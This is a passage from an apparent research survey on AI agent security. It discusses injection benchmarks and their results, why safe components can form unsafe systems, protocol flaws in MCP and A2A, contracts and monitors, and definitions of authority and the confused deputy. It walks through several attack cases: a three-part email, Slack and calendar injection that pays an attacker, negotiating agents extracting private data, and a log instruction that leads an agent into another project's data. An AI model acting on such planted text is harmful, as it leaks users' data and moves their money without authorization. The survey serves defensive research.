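The measurements are also limited because a language model judged the violations and each task ran only once per condition. Agents vary from run to run. In 150 pairs of runs, for instance, the agent broke the policy only with the original skills. In 1,162 pairs, it broke the policy only with the enlarged set. An analysis that used GPT-5 to trace the causes linked every one of those violations to an added skill, which is doubtful because chance alone should have produced some of them. Noise of this size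 could not account for a rise of 23 percentage points, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to report to two decimal places.

Even with no added skills, agents broke the task's policy in 35% of runs. The researchers ran no single-skill control on these tasks, so it is unclear how many of these violations came from conflicts between skills and how many from plain mistakes.

### Wider tests and current models

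Several benchmarks from 2026 have broader coverage. DTap simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and has 6,682 tasks. It can plant hostile material in tool descriptions, skills, messages and documents, or in several of these at once. In one case, the attacker uses an email to add a change of emergency contact to the user's to-do list, a Slack message to add a deposit to be paid to the emergency contact, and a calendar note to tell the agent to work through the list. Each entry could look like routine office work on its own, but an agent that follows all three sends money to the attacker.

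In DTap's tests with a harmless user and an outside attacker, attacks succeeded from 17.7% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% against Google's development kit with Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini agent also completed the most ordinary tasks of the eight agents, at 87.0%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.8% and fell to 25.2% of the attacks, so a highly useful agent doesn't have to be the least secure. Chen and colleagues report that combined attacks were highly effective.

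Hostile requests can also come from other agents. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests an assistant that has access to a user's private files and negotiates with a travel, property or insurance agent that may be malicious. The 864 attacks unfold over several turns and include plausible reasons for the requests. For example, a property agent might ask about retirement plans on the grounds that they could affect which house is suitable. Depending on the model, 37% to 88% of attempts to extract private information succeeded, as did 2% to 60% of attempts to cause unauthorized actions. The seven models date from 2025, and the more capable ones leaked more.

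For newer models, EvoRiskBench has the most informative scores. It tested three models in three harnesses, with the user's request always harmless.

| Model | Attack success | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.44% | 43.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.11% | 69.78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.81% | 68.15% |

Claude Opus 5 looks far safer, but it also completed far fewer tasks. Kuang and colleagues attribute part of its low attack success rate to safety mechanisms that often blocked or interrupted risky operations. That can't be the whole explanation, because in its own harness, Claude Code, it completed 73.33% of the users' tasks while attacks succeeded in at most about 13.3% of runs. That upper limit assumes that all of the roughly 60 successful attacks in its 1,350 runs across the three harnesses happened in Claude Code.

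Its average also obscures a high success rate for one type of attack. Destructive attacks delivered over the network succeeded in 17 of 30 runs, including all ten in Claude Code. A company whose agent fetches web content and can delete files would care more about that figure than about the 4.44%.

EvoRiskBench includes messages between agents, sub-agents and MCP services, which InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ASB left out. But each case starts from one entry point, so the benchmark doesn't test combinations of two or three.

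These rates also depend on how the testers chose their attacks. Kuang and colleagues kept a case only if it worked in at least two of three trial runs on one set-up. Chen and colleagues tuned DTap's attacks until they worked against an agent based on GPT-5.1. A 50% success rate in such a benchmark means half of the attacks known to work on one agent also worked on another, so it doesn't measure the chance that an email from a stranger will successfully attack an agent.

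Results from the new benchmarks differ on how much the harness matters. In EvoRiskBench, the average attack success rate varied by 54 percentage points between models but by only 5 between harnesses. Jin and colleagues found a bigger harness effect for GLM-5.1 but almost none for MiniMax-M2.7. Attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded 50.3% of the time in Codex and 33.5% in Claude Code. HarnessSecurity-Bench helps to explain this because Zhu and colleagues kept the model fixed and switched individual controls on and off in six coding harnesses. When the harness approved every action automatically, the share of harmful effects that the attacks achieved rose from 29.2% to 95.6%. A single setting can therefore matter more than the average difference between products, though the study tested only one model, GLM-5.2.

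### What a test of a whole workflow needs

To score a workflow, a tester needs a correct verdict on whether each step was legitimate, to compare with what the agent did. A benchmark that checks only the final payment can show that something went wrong, but not whether the fault lay in reading the email, passing on the request or accepting the credential. Surapani and colleagues argue that the verdict has to combine a record of who passed authority to whom with a record of where the content behind the action came from. In the approval-token attacks, for example, the token was genuine, but the correct verdict on the final release was still to refuse it.

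Whether an action is right also depends on what the user asked for, so the tester needs pairs of tasks in which the same action is right in one and wrong in the other. The invoice assistant provides a simple example.

| Agent's behaviour | "Summarise the invoices" | "Summarise the invoices and pay those that are due" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the inbox | Correct | Correct |
| Pays a genuine bill that is due | Wrong | Correct |
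| Pays a bill that exists only in the hostile email | Wrong | Wrong |
| Pays nothing | Correct | Wrong |

An agent that can't make payments gets a perfect score on the first request but fails the second, while an agent that pays whatever looks like a bill fails both. Only testing both requests shows whether the agent can tell an authorized payment from an unauthorized one. Zheng and colleagues used matched tasks like these when they tested a guard against CoSA. They added the authorization that the original tasks lacked.

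Li plans to build such verdicts into TaskBound, the proposed benchmark for supercomputers, which has no results yet. Each task would come with an explicit policy and a fixed check for breaches. In one scenario, a researcher who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. A hostile instruction in the job's log leads the agent to read project B's data. The operating system would allow this because the researcher belongs to project B, so the read would be a breach only under a policy for the task itself.

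Writing these policies will be hard. Li asks how users can set the scope of scientific work that is exploratory by nature. In ConVerse, the correct answer is often a matter of degree. For example, the assistant may tell an estate agent that the user needs a guest room for family visits, but not who visits, how often or from where. Reasonable people can also disagree about whether a request already contains permission, as the job candidate's case showed. A benchmark should publish its policies along with its scores, so readers can see what it counted as a breach.

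Workflow tests also need more than one session. Most testers want every run to start from the same clean state so that results are repeatable. HarnessSecurity-Bench gives each run a fresh container (a sealed-off copy of the working environment), and EvoRiskBench destroys its containers after use. But this also removes anything an attack leaves behind. A test of the route into Cline would need to keep the project's cache between the sorting job and the nightly release while resetting everything else. A third session could then check whether the attacker's access survived the clean-up, which would start to fill the empty rows in the March audit.

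Finally, benchmark results have to include utility alongside security for every configuration. Five harnesses in HarnessSecurity-Bench let users mark a project as untrusted. Doing so cut the attack success rate from 75.3% to 40.3% and utility from 100% to 80%. But Gemini CLI did not start in any of its 40 runs, which accounts for the whole loss of utility and part of the drop in attack success. The other four harnesses kept all their utility, and the attack success rate against them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

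Some security controls make agents less useful even when they work as intended. Cutting off network access reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also reduced utility by 24.5 points, nearly all of it in tasks that needed the network. Limiting the agent to an approved list of commands reduced attack success by 48.1 points and utility by only 1.5 points. The network block scores higher on security alone, but most users would probably choose the command list.

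### The case for simpler tests

AgentDojo's tasks can require an agent to take several steps, such as searching a calendar, reading a message and sending a reply. The attack has to work across all of these steps, which makes AgentDojo a better test than a single prompt. But however many steps the agent takes, the hostile text comes in through one interface, and nothing it leaves behind affects a later session. Gomaa and colleagues classify AgentDojo as a test of one agent in a single turn, and Chen and colleagues note that it adds its hostile instructions directly to a tool's output.

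A better argument for single-channel tests is that they show where a fault is. If an agent obeys hostile text in a tool description and nothing else in the test is hostile, the developer knows what to fix. When a failure passes through an email, a memory store and two agents, any of the four could be the cause. CoSA had to use a language model to work out which skills had contributed to each violation, and the model's answers were too uniform to be fully convincing.

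Workflow tests can recover some of this precision by changing one thing at a time. Zhu and colleagues switched single controls on and off, and Jin and colleagues removed the supporting files. Both methods multiply the number of runs. HarnessSecurity-Bench has only 23 tasks, but it took 2,500 runs and more than 2.2 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Whether to run simple or complex tests should depend on how the agent does on the simple ones. More than half of EvoRiskBench's attacks through a single entry point succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its developers have little reason to test ordered triples yet. Against Claude Opus 5, 4.44% succeeded, and another few hundred single-channel attacks of the same kind would probably reveal little outside its known weak spots. It would be more useful to test combinations in the next thousand runs, and CoSA's method of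 following outputs from one skill to the next is a sensible way to choose them.

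## Why safe components can form an unsafe system

A developer can't conclude that an agent system is safe just because tests of every component found no fault. Some harmful results require abilities that no single component has, so testing each component more thoroughly would not rule them out. A small formal model makes this precise and shows what a developer would have to know to check the whole system.

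### Two agents and one rule

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reduces the problem to two agents. One has ability u₁, the other has ability u₂, and a forbidden result f becomes possible only when both abilities are available. In the invoice example, u₁ could be the ability to read text from strangers, u₂ the ability to make payments, and f a payment that a stranger chose.

Spera writes a rule as a pair (S, T). Once every item in the set S is present, every item in T becomes available as well. The example has a single rule, with S = {u₁, u₂} and T = {f}. The closure of a set of abilities A, written cl(A), is everything that the rules eventually make available to someone who starts with A. To compute it, start with A and apply the rules in rounds:

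C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with every T whose S lies wholly inside Cᵢ

The closure is complete when a round adds nothing new. A set of abilities is safe if its closure contains no forbidden result.

| Starting abilities | Does the rule apply? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {u₁} | No, u₂ is missing | {u₁} | Yes |
| {u₂} | No, u₁ is missing | {u₂} | Yes |
| {u₁, u₂} | Yes | {u₁, u₂, f} | No |

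The two agents are each safe alone but unsafe together, which completes the proof. Spera's further claim that better component design cannot repair the failure is too strong. Taking abilities away never makes a safe set unsafe, so a developer could ban payments in every agent. No combination of agents would then reach f, but nobody could use the system to pay a bill.

### Why a graph of links misses it

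Engineers often draw a system as a graph, in which an arrow from one ability to another means that having the first is enough to get the second. Such a graph cannot express the two-agent case, because every graph on these three points gets at least one row of the table wrong. An arrow from u₁ to f would mark the first agent as unsafe by itself, and an arrow from u₂ to f would do the same for the second. Without either arrow, the graph would wrongly show the pair as safe.

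In a graph, anything reachable lies at the end of a path that starts from one ability, and any agent with that ability could have followed the path alone. Therefore cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and joining two safe agents never creates a new danger. An engineer can add a fourth point for "both u₁ and u₂", but it works only if reaching it requires both of its incoming arrows, and that requirement is equivalent to the joint rule.

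Testing agents in pairs isn't enough either. If a forbidden result needs three abilities and three agents have one each, no pair can produce it, but all three together can.

### What the theorem is worth in practice

Joint conditions are common in ordinary work. In Spera's travel example, an agent can find the best price only once it has the customer's profile, a list of flights and a list of hotels. Spera examined 900 multi-tool trajectories (records of the tool calls that make up a task) from two public datasets and found at least one such dependency in 42.6% of them. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

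The ToolBench figure comes from an automated rule. Two people labelled a tenth of that sample by hand and largely agreed with each other, but Spera accepts that the rule could still overcount or undercount joint dependencies. More importantly, a joint dependency is not in itself dangerous, and most of the 42.6% are presumably as harmless as the price search. The figure therefore shows only how often a simple graph would misdescribe a task. The CoSA experiments, in which agents broke policy far more often with several skills than with one, are better evidence of how often combinations do harm.

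Spera grants that the mathematics is old. The rules are Horn clauses, a form of logic that computer scientists analysed in the 1970s, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine privileges. Spera presents only the application to AI agents as new. Spera also has a commercial interest, since Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and a provisional patent covers the method.

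In this model, checking the whole system takes little computation once somebody has written down the rules. A developer can pool the abilities of all the agents and compute one closure, in time proportional to n + mk for n abilities and m rules of at most k conditions each. Knowing the rules is harder. Cline's developers would have needed a rule that an outsider who can write to the project's cache can get the publishing tokens if a release job loads files from that cache, and anyone who had thought of that rule would have had little need to compute the closure.

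The model is also coarse, since an ability is either present or absent, and an agent that has an ability never loses it. If a user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices and pay those that are due, the task needs both u₁ and u₂, so the closure contains f regardless of any safeguards between the inbox and the bank. The absence of f from the closure rules out the harm if the list of rules is complete, but the presence of f shows only that the harm is possible.

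### Leaks of rights and leaks of secrets

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied a harder version of this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They asked whether a program could determine in advance if anyone might ever obtain a right they should not have. Their model is a table with a row for each user or process, a column for each file or other object, and rights in the cells. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights or by creating or destroying rows and columns.

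One of their examples already contains Spera's joint condition. Suppose Ann may read a file and Bob has the right to read through Ann. A command that checks for both rights then gives Bob a third right, brief access to the file.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether a leak is possible. In outline, the table can imitate a general-purpose computer, so predicting a leak is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

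The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular systems. The 1976 paper gives a method for systems in which every command makes a single change. (In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected an error in the proof of how hard that case is.) But creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes, and Harrison and colleagues admitted that the restriction was not very realistic. Bishop's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a more encouraging result from the same year: Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system for which the time to find the answer grows linearly with the system's size.

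The 1976 model differs from Spera's in allowing new things to be created. Spera's closure is over a fixed list of abilities, so it has to stop growing once it includes them all. An agent that creates sub-agents, files and tokens as it works is closer to the 1976 model, so a developer who wants a definite answer has to limit what the agent can create or ask a narrower question.

Other researchers studied non-interference, the requirement that nothing done by people with secret access may change what everyone else can observe. Two systems can each meet this requirement and still leak secrets when connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that the connected system also meets it if there is no feedback, meaning that neither system's output returns to it through the other. They also found a way to connect systems with feedback while preserving non-interference. *A hookup theorem for multilevel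 security* (McCullough, 1990) described another property, restrictiveness, which a connected system always has if all its parts have it.

Whether a system made of safe components is itself safe depends on which safety property the designer chooses and how the components connect. The easier case is a system without feedback. Agent systems have feedback because an agent sends requests to tools and reads their replies.

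### Five protocols and eight pairings

The theorem uses an invented rule, so it can't show whether real agent protocols have such gaps. Zheng and colleagues, who analysed the Snyk leak, looked for them with a system called AgentThread. It turns the text of a protocol's specification into a model of states and permitted steps. A program then searches the model for a sequence of steps that breaks a security rule. Where possible, the researchers replayed the sequences it found on the protocol's real software.

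The study covered MCP and four other protocols. Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand tasks to another. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) focuses on verifying identities, the Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to editors, and the Agent Communication Protocol covers sessions and capabilities. Each protocol was put through eleven checks. Of the 55 results, 35 were failures, 10 were passes, and 10 did not apply or fell outside the scope.

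The 35 failures differ in seriousness. MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise tool output, but the standard developer kit broke this rule by doing no sanitising, and five test injections went through unchanged. A2A has no rule against an agent passing on more authority than it received, but the check still failed because the researchers think there should be one.

They then joined the models in eight pairs. Each joint model includes a bridge, the software that carries content from one protocol to the other. Of 43 security obligations across the eight pairs, 30 had a counterexample. Every pair had failures, ranging from two of four obligations for two linked A2A systems to seven of nine for MCP with A2A.

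In the MCP and A2A case, an MCP tool returns hostile text, which crosses the bridge to an agent that coordinates others through A2A. An agent further down the chain then gains more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol's log covers the bridge, so there is no complete record of the escalation.

The theorem concerns parts that are each safe by themselves, whereas here MCP had already failed the check on hostile content and A2A had failed the check on delegation. Repairing either one might break the chain. The pairing of ANP with MCP is closer to the theorem's case, since ANP passed its identity check. But verifying who sent a message doesn't establish whether the message is safe to act on.

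The count of 30 also depends on which obligations the researchers chose to write. They searched only runs of up to 12 operations with a few agents. A counterexample found this way holds in the model, but an obligation that passed could still fail in a longer run. They tested real software for only two of the eight pairings. The other six results concern behavior that the specifications permit but a careful developer might prevent.

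### The rule that nobody owns

Zheng and colleagues also recorded, for four of the protocols, who is supposed to apply each security control and whether the software does so. They found 32 gaps. In 18, the specification names a responsible party, but the developer kit has no mechanism for applying the control. Only one control, ANP's identity check, was both assigned and enforced.

They found no party responsible for rules that span two protocols. No specification covers the bridge between chained MCP servers, the coordinating agent in A2A, or MCP tools that run inside a coding agent. The missing rule in the Snyk leak also spanned two protocols, and no party was responsible for it.

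The host is the obvious choice for checking whether components are safe together, since MCP already makes it responsible for security policy in general. That could work when one host makes all the calls. It works less well when the host passes a task to another company's agent, because the host can't see which tools that agent uses and the other company can't see where the request came from. A protocol could require the bridge between the two systems to carry that information, but the protocols on each side would need a common format for it.

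*AgentRFC*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), makes this a design principle called Composition Safety. Security properties that hold for each protocol must still hold when shared infrastructure connects the protocols. Five joint models violated 20 of the 21 conditions the researchers derived from this principle. They describe these findings as preliminary and withheld the full traces until they had reported the problems to the affected projects.

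The drop from 20 in 21 to 30 in 43 does not mean that protocols improved, because the later study used different models and included 12 controls that check whether the bridge itself adds anything improper. The earlier conditions were also very strict. One forbids any link between a design gap in one protocol and a change of state in the other, though a bridge is meant to let one side affect the other. A more useful principle would specify which effects may cross, roughly as a contract does.

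### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent that guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorized limit, provided a policy service supplies valid authorization data.

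*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) sets out when one agent can safely hand work to another under such contracts:

- The first agent's output has the type that the second expects.
- That output, together with whatever the handover itself ensures, satisfies everything the second agent assumes.
- The first agent's rules allow nothing that the second agent's rules prohibit.
- If the first agent recovers from an error, its new state still satisfies the second agent's assumptions.

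When agents keep their contracts only most of the time, their individual success rates aren't enough to calculate how often they all succeed together. Suppose ten agents each keep their contract in 95% of a system's runs. If their successes are independent, all ten keep their contracts in about 60% of runs. Without that assumption, the rates guarantee only that all ten do so in at least 50% of runs.

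The promises must also, taken together, imply the overall safety requirement. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about local obligations in groups of learning agents. An orchestrator that promises to read only the user's inbox and a finance agent that promises to use only the company's payment service can both keep their promises while the attacker gets paid. A promise to pay only bills that the user has approved would prevent this, provided someone can check the approval.

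*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) shows how such a check can fail between approval and payment. (This Zheng, of the security company ZAST.AI, is not one of the researchers above.) In its example, a gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and an adapter replaces that name with a bank account number. If a faulty adapter inserts the attacker's account, every later check still passes. The adapter's signature is genuine, payment is an allowed operation, and a permit issued after the replacement matches the attacker's account.

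They prove that seven conditions together prevent this, even if the language model proposes whatever the attacker wants.

| Condition | What it requires of a payment |
|---|---|
| Authenticated origin | The task starts from a grant signed by someone entitled to give it |
| Compatible contracts | Each component delivers what the next one assumes |
| Continuity | Any change to a field such as the account number comes with independent evidence that it is correct |
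| No amplification | Authority doesn't grow along the way without a new grant, and outside data needs a specific release |
| Exact binding | The permit and the bank refer to the same payment in every detail |
| Freshness | The bank's side checks again, just before paying, that the permit is valid and unused |
| Complete mediation | There is no other route by which the payment could go out |

The prototype let no harmful effect through in 2,560 simulated attacks, while the best of the incomplete set-ups let through 65.6%. The same people designed the faults and the defence, and the tests used no language model, so the results mainly confirm that the program does what the theorem requires. The last condition looks the hardest to meet, because an agent with a general command line may have many ways to reach the same service, and one unguarded route removes the guarantee.

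A simpler approach is to combine policies by intersection, so that the system allows only what every policy allows. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, prove for their policy language, MAPL, that adding a policy can then only narrow what an agent may do. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) has a similar theorem, which holds only if both contracts define resources, costs and data flows in the same way. Intersection doesn't solve the two-agent case by itself. If every policy permits both reading mail and making payments, so does their intersection, so at least one policy has to restrict the combination. MAPL can do this through signed records of earlier steps, for example by allowing an export only after the data has been anonymised.

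*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) puts the overall requirement into the contract. An agent must attach to each tool call a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract, and a separate program checks the proof before the call runs. In the paper's example, a trip has a total budget of 2,000 euros. Two bookings of 1,100 euros would each be acceptable alone, but after making one, the agent could not prove that the other was allowed. The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, but it depends on accurate descriptions of what the tools do, and the paper develops it only for one agent under one contract.

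### A monitor that sees the whole history

A rule about combinations is easier to apply when the whole history is visible. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built a shared monitor called FORGE for this purpose (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). It records messages, tool calls and results across all the agents and tracks which events could have influenced others. It checks each action against the policy before the action runs.

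One of its rules blocks an action that sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. None of these conditions is a fault by itself. This is a joint rule like the one in the two-agent case, and the outgoing request in the Snyk attack would have met all three conditions.

FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a database query language so restricted that evaluation always ends with a definite answer. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) shows that Spera's closure model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog. The monitor avoids the 1976 impossibility result partly because of Datalog's restrictions and partly because its task is easier. It only has to determine whether the next action breaks a rule, given what has happened so far, whereas the 1976 result by Harrison and colleagues concerns whether any future sequence of commands could leak a right.

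The guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and its records of events and influences are accurate. The policy also has to express what the user wants, because the monitor will enforce even a wrong policy.

FORGE can make agents more or less useful, depending on the task and the policy. Palumbo and colleagues used it to enforce business rules in τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail ones. On AgentDojo, they combined a policy about influence with a defence that repeats the user's request to the model. Adding the monitor cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

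A rule against payments that depend on outside text would block the bills the user wants paid along with the attacker's, because genuine invoices also come from outside the company. Zheng and Yang allow a narrow exception, in which a trusted component releases one value from an untrusted source into one field, such as an amount of up to 20,000 cents. That limits how much a forged invoice can cost, but somebody still has to decide which invoices qualify for the exception.

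## Authority: what an agent may do and what it can bring about

Like "authorized", "authority" has several meanings. Researchers use it to mean the operations a mechanism permits, the effects an agent can cause, or what somebody meant the agent to be able to do. An agent can have authority in one sense but not another, and attacks like the invoice payment depend on that difference.

### Permission and authority

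Researchers who study capabilities, the unforgeable references that Hardy preferred, separate the first two senses. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines a program's permissions as the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly. The program's authority is usually larger, because it also includes the effects it can cause through other programs.

Suppose Alice has permission to read a file and to send Bob messages, but Bob does not have permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file but not the permission, and neither of them has broken a rule. Bob's authority depends on both Alice's permissions and her behaviour. If she stops forwarding the text, he loses the authority even though no permission has changed.

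Miller and Shapiro adapted this from Bishop and Snyder, who in 1979 distinguished two kinds of transfer. In a de jure transfer, Bob would receive the right itself, and the system's records would show it. In a de facto transfer, he receives the text that the right gives access to, without any change to the records.

Nobody can generally predict whether Bob will get the text, but an engineer can calculate a limit. An engineer who looks only at the permissions, and assumes that every program does the worst they allow, will get either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Knowing how some of the programs behave can turn a "maybe" into a "no". For example, if Alice is a fixed program that sends Bob only the length of the file, Bob can't get the text from her. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms and of these limits, using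 a small programming language.

The tighter calculation works badly for agents. A developer can rely on ordinary code to refuse every payment above a certain amount, but a language model that refuses 98% of hostile requests may still carry out the next one. A cautious engineer therefore has to assume that the model will at some point do anything its tools allow.

A program may also need access to far more than the user wants it to act on. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. The first, cp, receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. With the second, cat, the user's command shell can open both files and pass them to the program. In practice cat also runs with all the user's rights, but it could copy the file without them. An agent told to "pay the printer's invoice" is more like cp, because it has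 to find the invoice before it can pay it.

### Two words for three ideas

In August 2026, specialists in capabilities argued on their mailing list about the words "permission" and "authority". Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, complained that the two are nearly synonymous in ordinary English and suggested replacing both with one new word. Nicol took authority to mean the effects an actor can cause, and permission to mean the effects a policy allows.

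Alan Karp defined permission as the ability to invoke something, and authority as what follows from invoking it. Karp gave the example of a website whose home page is a file that only the administrator and the web server may read. Any visitor can see the contents by requesting the page from the server, so visitors have authority to see what is in the file without permission to read it.

Both of Karp's terms describe what a system can do, the first directly and the second through its other parts, whereas Nicol's "permission" describes what somebody's policy allows, which an engineer can't always discover by examining the system. Mark Miller, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, also considered intention. He described the confused deputy as one of many bugs in which a participant has more authority than intended. Rob Meijer compared this to lending a car. The borrower gets the intended authority to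 drive somebody to hospital and the unintended authority to drive into a canal, because the owner can't lend a car that can do only the first.

Another participant, Matt Rice, objected that "has authority" sounds like "is authorized" and wanted to use the neutral word "ability" for what an agent can bring about. Miller preferred to keep the existing words but admitted that even specialists misstate the distinction. Rice has a point, because in Miller's usage the stranger who sent the hostile invoice had authority to make the payment, a claim almost anyone else would find absurd.

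Two adjectives avoid most of the trouble. An agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs and agents. Its granted authority is what the principals behind a task have conferred on it for that task. Miller's bug is then whatever falls under the first but not the second:

excess authority = effective authority − granted authority

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses "effective authority" differently, to mean what an agent is authorized to do under the limits its principal has set. In the paper's example, a research agent has the "technical capability" to construct a valid order to a broker, but placing one is outside its effective authority. The paper adds that telling an agent to act as a research analyst does not create an enforceable limit.

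### The invoice payment in all three senses

The three senses give different answers for every party in the invoice example. The user has asked only for a summary.

| Party | Permissions | Effective authority | Granted authority for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender of the hostile email | Put a message in the inbox | Cause a payment, if the agents act on the message | None |
| Orchestrator | Read the inbox and pass work to the finance sub-agent | Read the mail and cause payments through the sub-agent | Read the invoices and summarise them |
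| Finance sub-agent | Call the payment tool | Make payments | None, since the task needs no payment |

An audit of the orchestrator's permissions would correctly show that it can't call the payment tool, but would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether it could cause a payment. Similarly, Cline's sorting job had no permission to publish, but the shared cache gave it effective authority to do so.

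Effective authority can shrink without any change in permissions. Suppose the developer rewrites the finance sub-agent's software so that it pays only bills the user has approved on screen. All three parties keep their permissions, but the sender and the orchestrator can no longer cause a payment without the user's approval.

Granted authority changes with the request. If the user also asks the assistant to pay the bills that are due, its granted authority expands, but its permissions and effective authority do not change.

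### Defining the confused deputy

Formal definitions of the confused deputy differ in which of these senses they use. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use permissions. They write R for the set of permitted pairs, so that (user, calendar) ∈ R means that the user may access the calendar. A confused deputy occurs when three things are true:

1. (user, target) ∉ R: the user may not access the target.
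2. (agent, target) ∈ R: the agent may.
3. The agent accesses the target while working on the user's task.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query with its own access rights, it gives the employee data they could not have retrieved themselves.

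This definition fits the salary case but misses some versions of the invoice case. If the user is an accountant who may pay the company's bills, the first condition is not met, although a stranger still gets the money. Siu and colleagues would class that case as indirect prompt injection. In *Beyond Proof of Possession*, Gallo (2026) instead compares the agent's action with the authority that the request itself carries (C₀). If C₀ covers reading the inbox but not making payments, the payment is a confused-deputy failure regardless of the accountant's other rights.

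*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), on which Gallo builds, also requires a causal link: the deputy must act as a consequence of the user's request. Otherwise an agent that happened to run the payroll during the employee's session would count as confused. Even with this link, the definition is too broad. In Karp's example, the visitor may not read the file but the server may, and the server reads it as a result of the visitor's request. This meets all the conditions, yet the site's owner wants it to happen. Hardy's compiler also met them whenever it wrote its usage statistics, as the staff intended. Overwriting the billing file was a fault because nobody had meant users to be able to cause that, so a satisfactory definition has to refer to granted authority.

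Gallo's C₀ could include the server's right to read the home page, which would solve the problem for the website. But Gallo leaves open how a system should choose C₀. For an agent, choosing C₀ means turning an ordinary sentence into a list of permitted operations.

Gallo proves that once somebody has chosen C₀, no effect of the request can exceed it, provided that every action passes through a check and the system attributes every effect to the request that caused it. The second condition is hard to satisfy when influence travels through stored data. A request may change a file and finish, and a later job may read that file and start what looks like a new task. The route Khan found into Cline ran from the sorting job to the nightly release in this way.

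### Conditions for a secure action

Siu and colleagues also define when any single action is secure. The answer depends on the action's context, which includes the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the authenticated sources and the permissions in R. An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

- **Task alignment:** the request is one the agent may pursue, and the steps so far serve it.
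- **Action alignment:** this action serves the request.
- **Source authorization:** every instruction behind the action came from an authenticated source, or the action serves the request.
- **Data isolation:** R permits each flow of information from its source to its destination.

The "or" in the third condition lets an agent follow a recipe from a website when the user has asked it to. But the second condition already requires the action to serve the request, so the third can never fail on its own. This undermines one of the researchers' examples, in which a user asks for ingredients and the recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. The researchers say the purchase serves the request and the violation is letting a stranger choose the card, but under their formula the purchase would still pass the source authorization condition.

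Asking who may choose each detail of an action can fix the formula. For example, an agent may take an oven temperature from a website, but it must let the user choose the payment card. Zheng and Yang take a similar approach when they let an outside source supply a single field of a payment.

The definition also relies on oracle functions, Siu and colleagues' term for idealised procedures that identify, for example, which inputs caused an action. They say these functions specify the information a defence would need, and describe finding the responsible input as an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The framework covers one agent acting for one user and does not specify how authority passes to a sub-agent.

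### How AuthorityLens measures authority

A developer can measure effective authority without solving that problem, because it depends on what a system makes possible and not on why a model acted. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, do this for three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who built DTap.) The method has four steps:

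1. List the outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and state how to tell whether each has happened.
2. For each outcome, find the groups of principals that can bring it about together. A user who approves, an assistant that runs commands and a model that reviews requests each count as one principal.
3. Keep only the groups in which every member is necessary. These are the minimal sufficient coalitions.
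4. Repeat this for every state the configuration allows, for example with more sub-agents running, and collect the coalitions.

The paper illustrates this with a bank that may need to compensate a client. In the first design, the case handler has no access to payments, so no coalition can pay. In the second, the case handler can pay alone. In the third, the case handler requests the payment and a reviewer must approve it, so the only coalition that can pay is the two of them together.

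Three measures summarise the coalitions. System Authority, v, is the share of the listed outcomes that at least one coalition can bring about. Authority Separation, m̄, is the size of the smallest coalition for each achievable outcome, averaged over those outcomes. Principal Authority, a(p), measures how much one principal p can contribute:

a(p) = (1/n) × [1/d(p, x₁) + 1/d(p, x₂) + … + 1/d(p, xₙ)]

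Here n is the number of listed outcomes, and d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x that includes p. For each outcome, a principal scores 1 if it can achieve the outcome alone, 1/2 if it needs one other principal, and 0 if it can't help.

| Bank design | v | m̄ | Case handler's score | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to payments | 0 | Undefined | 0 | No reviewer |
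| Case handler pays alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | No reviewer |
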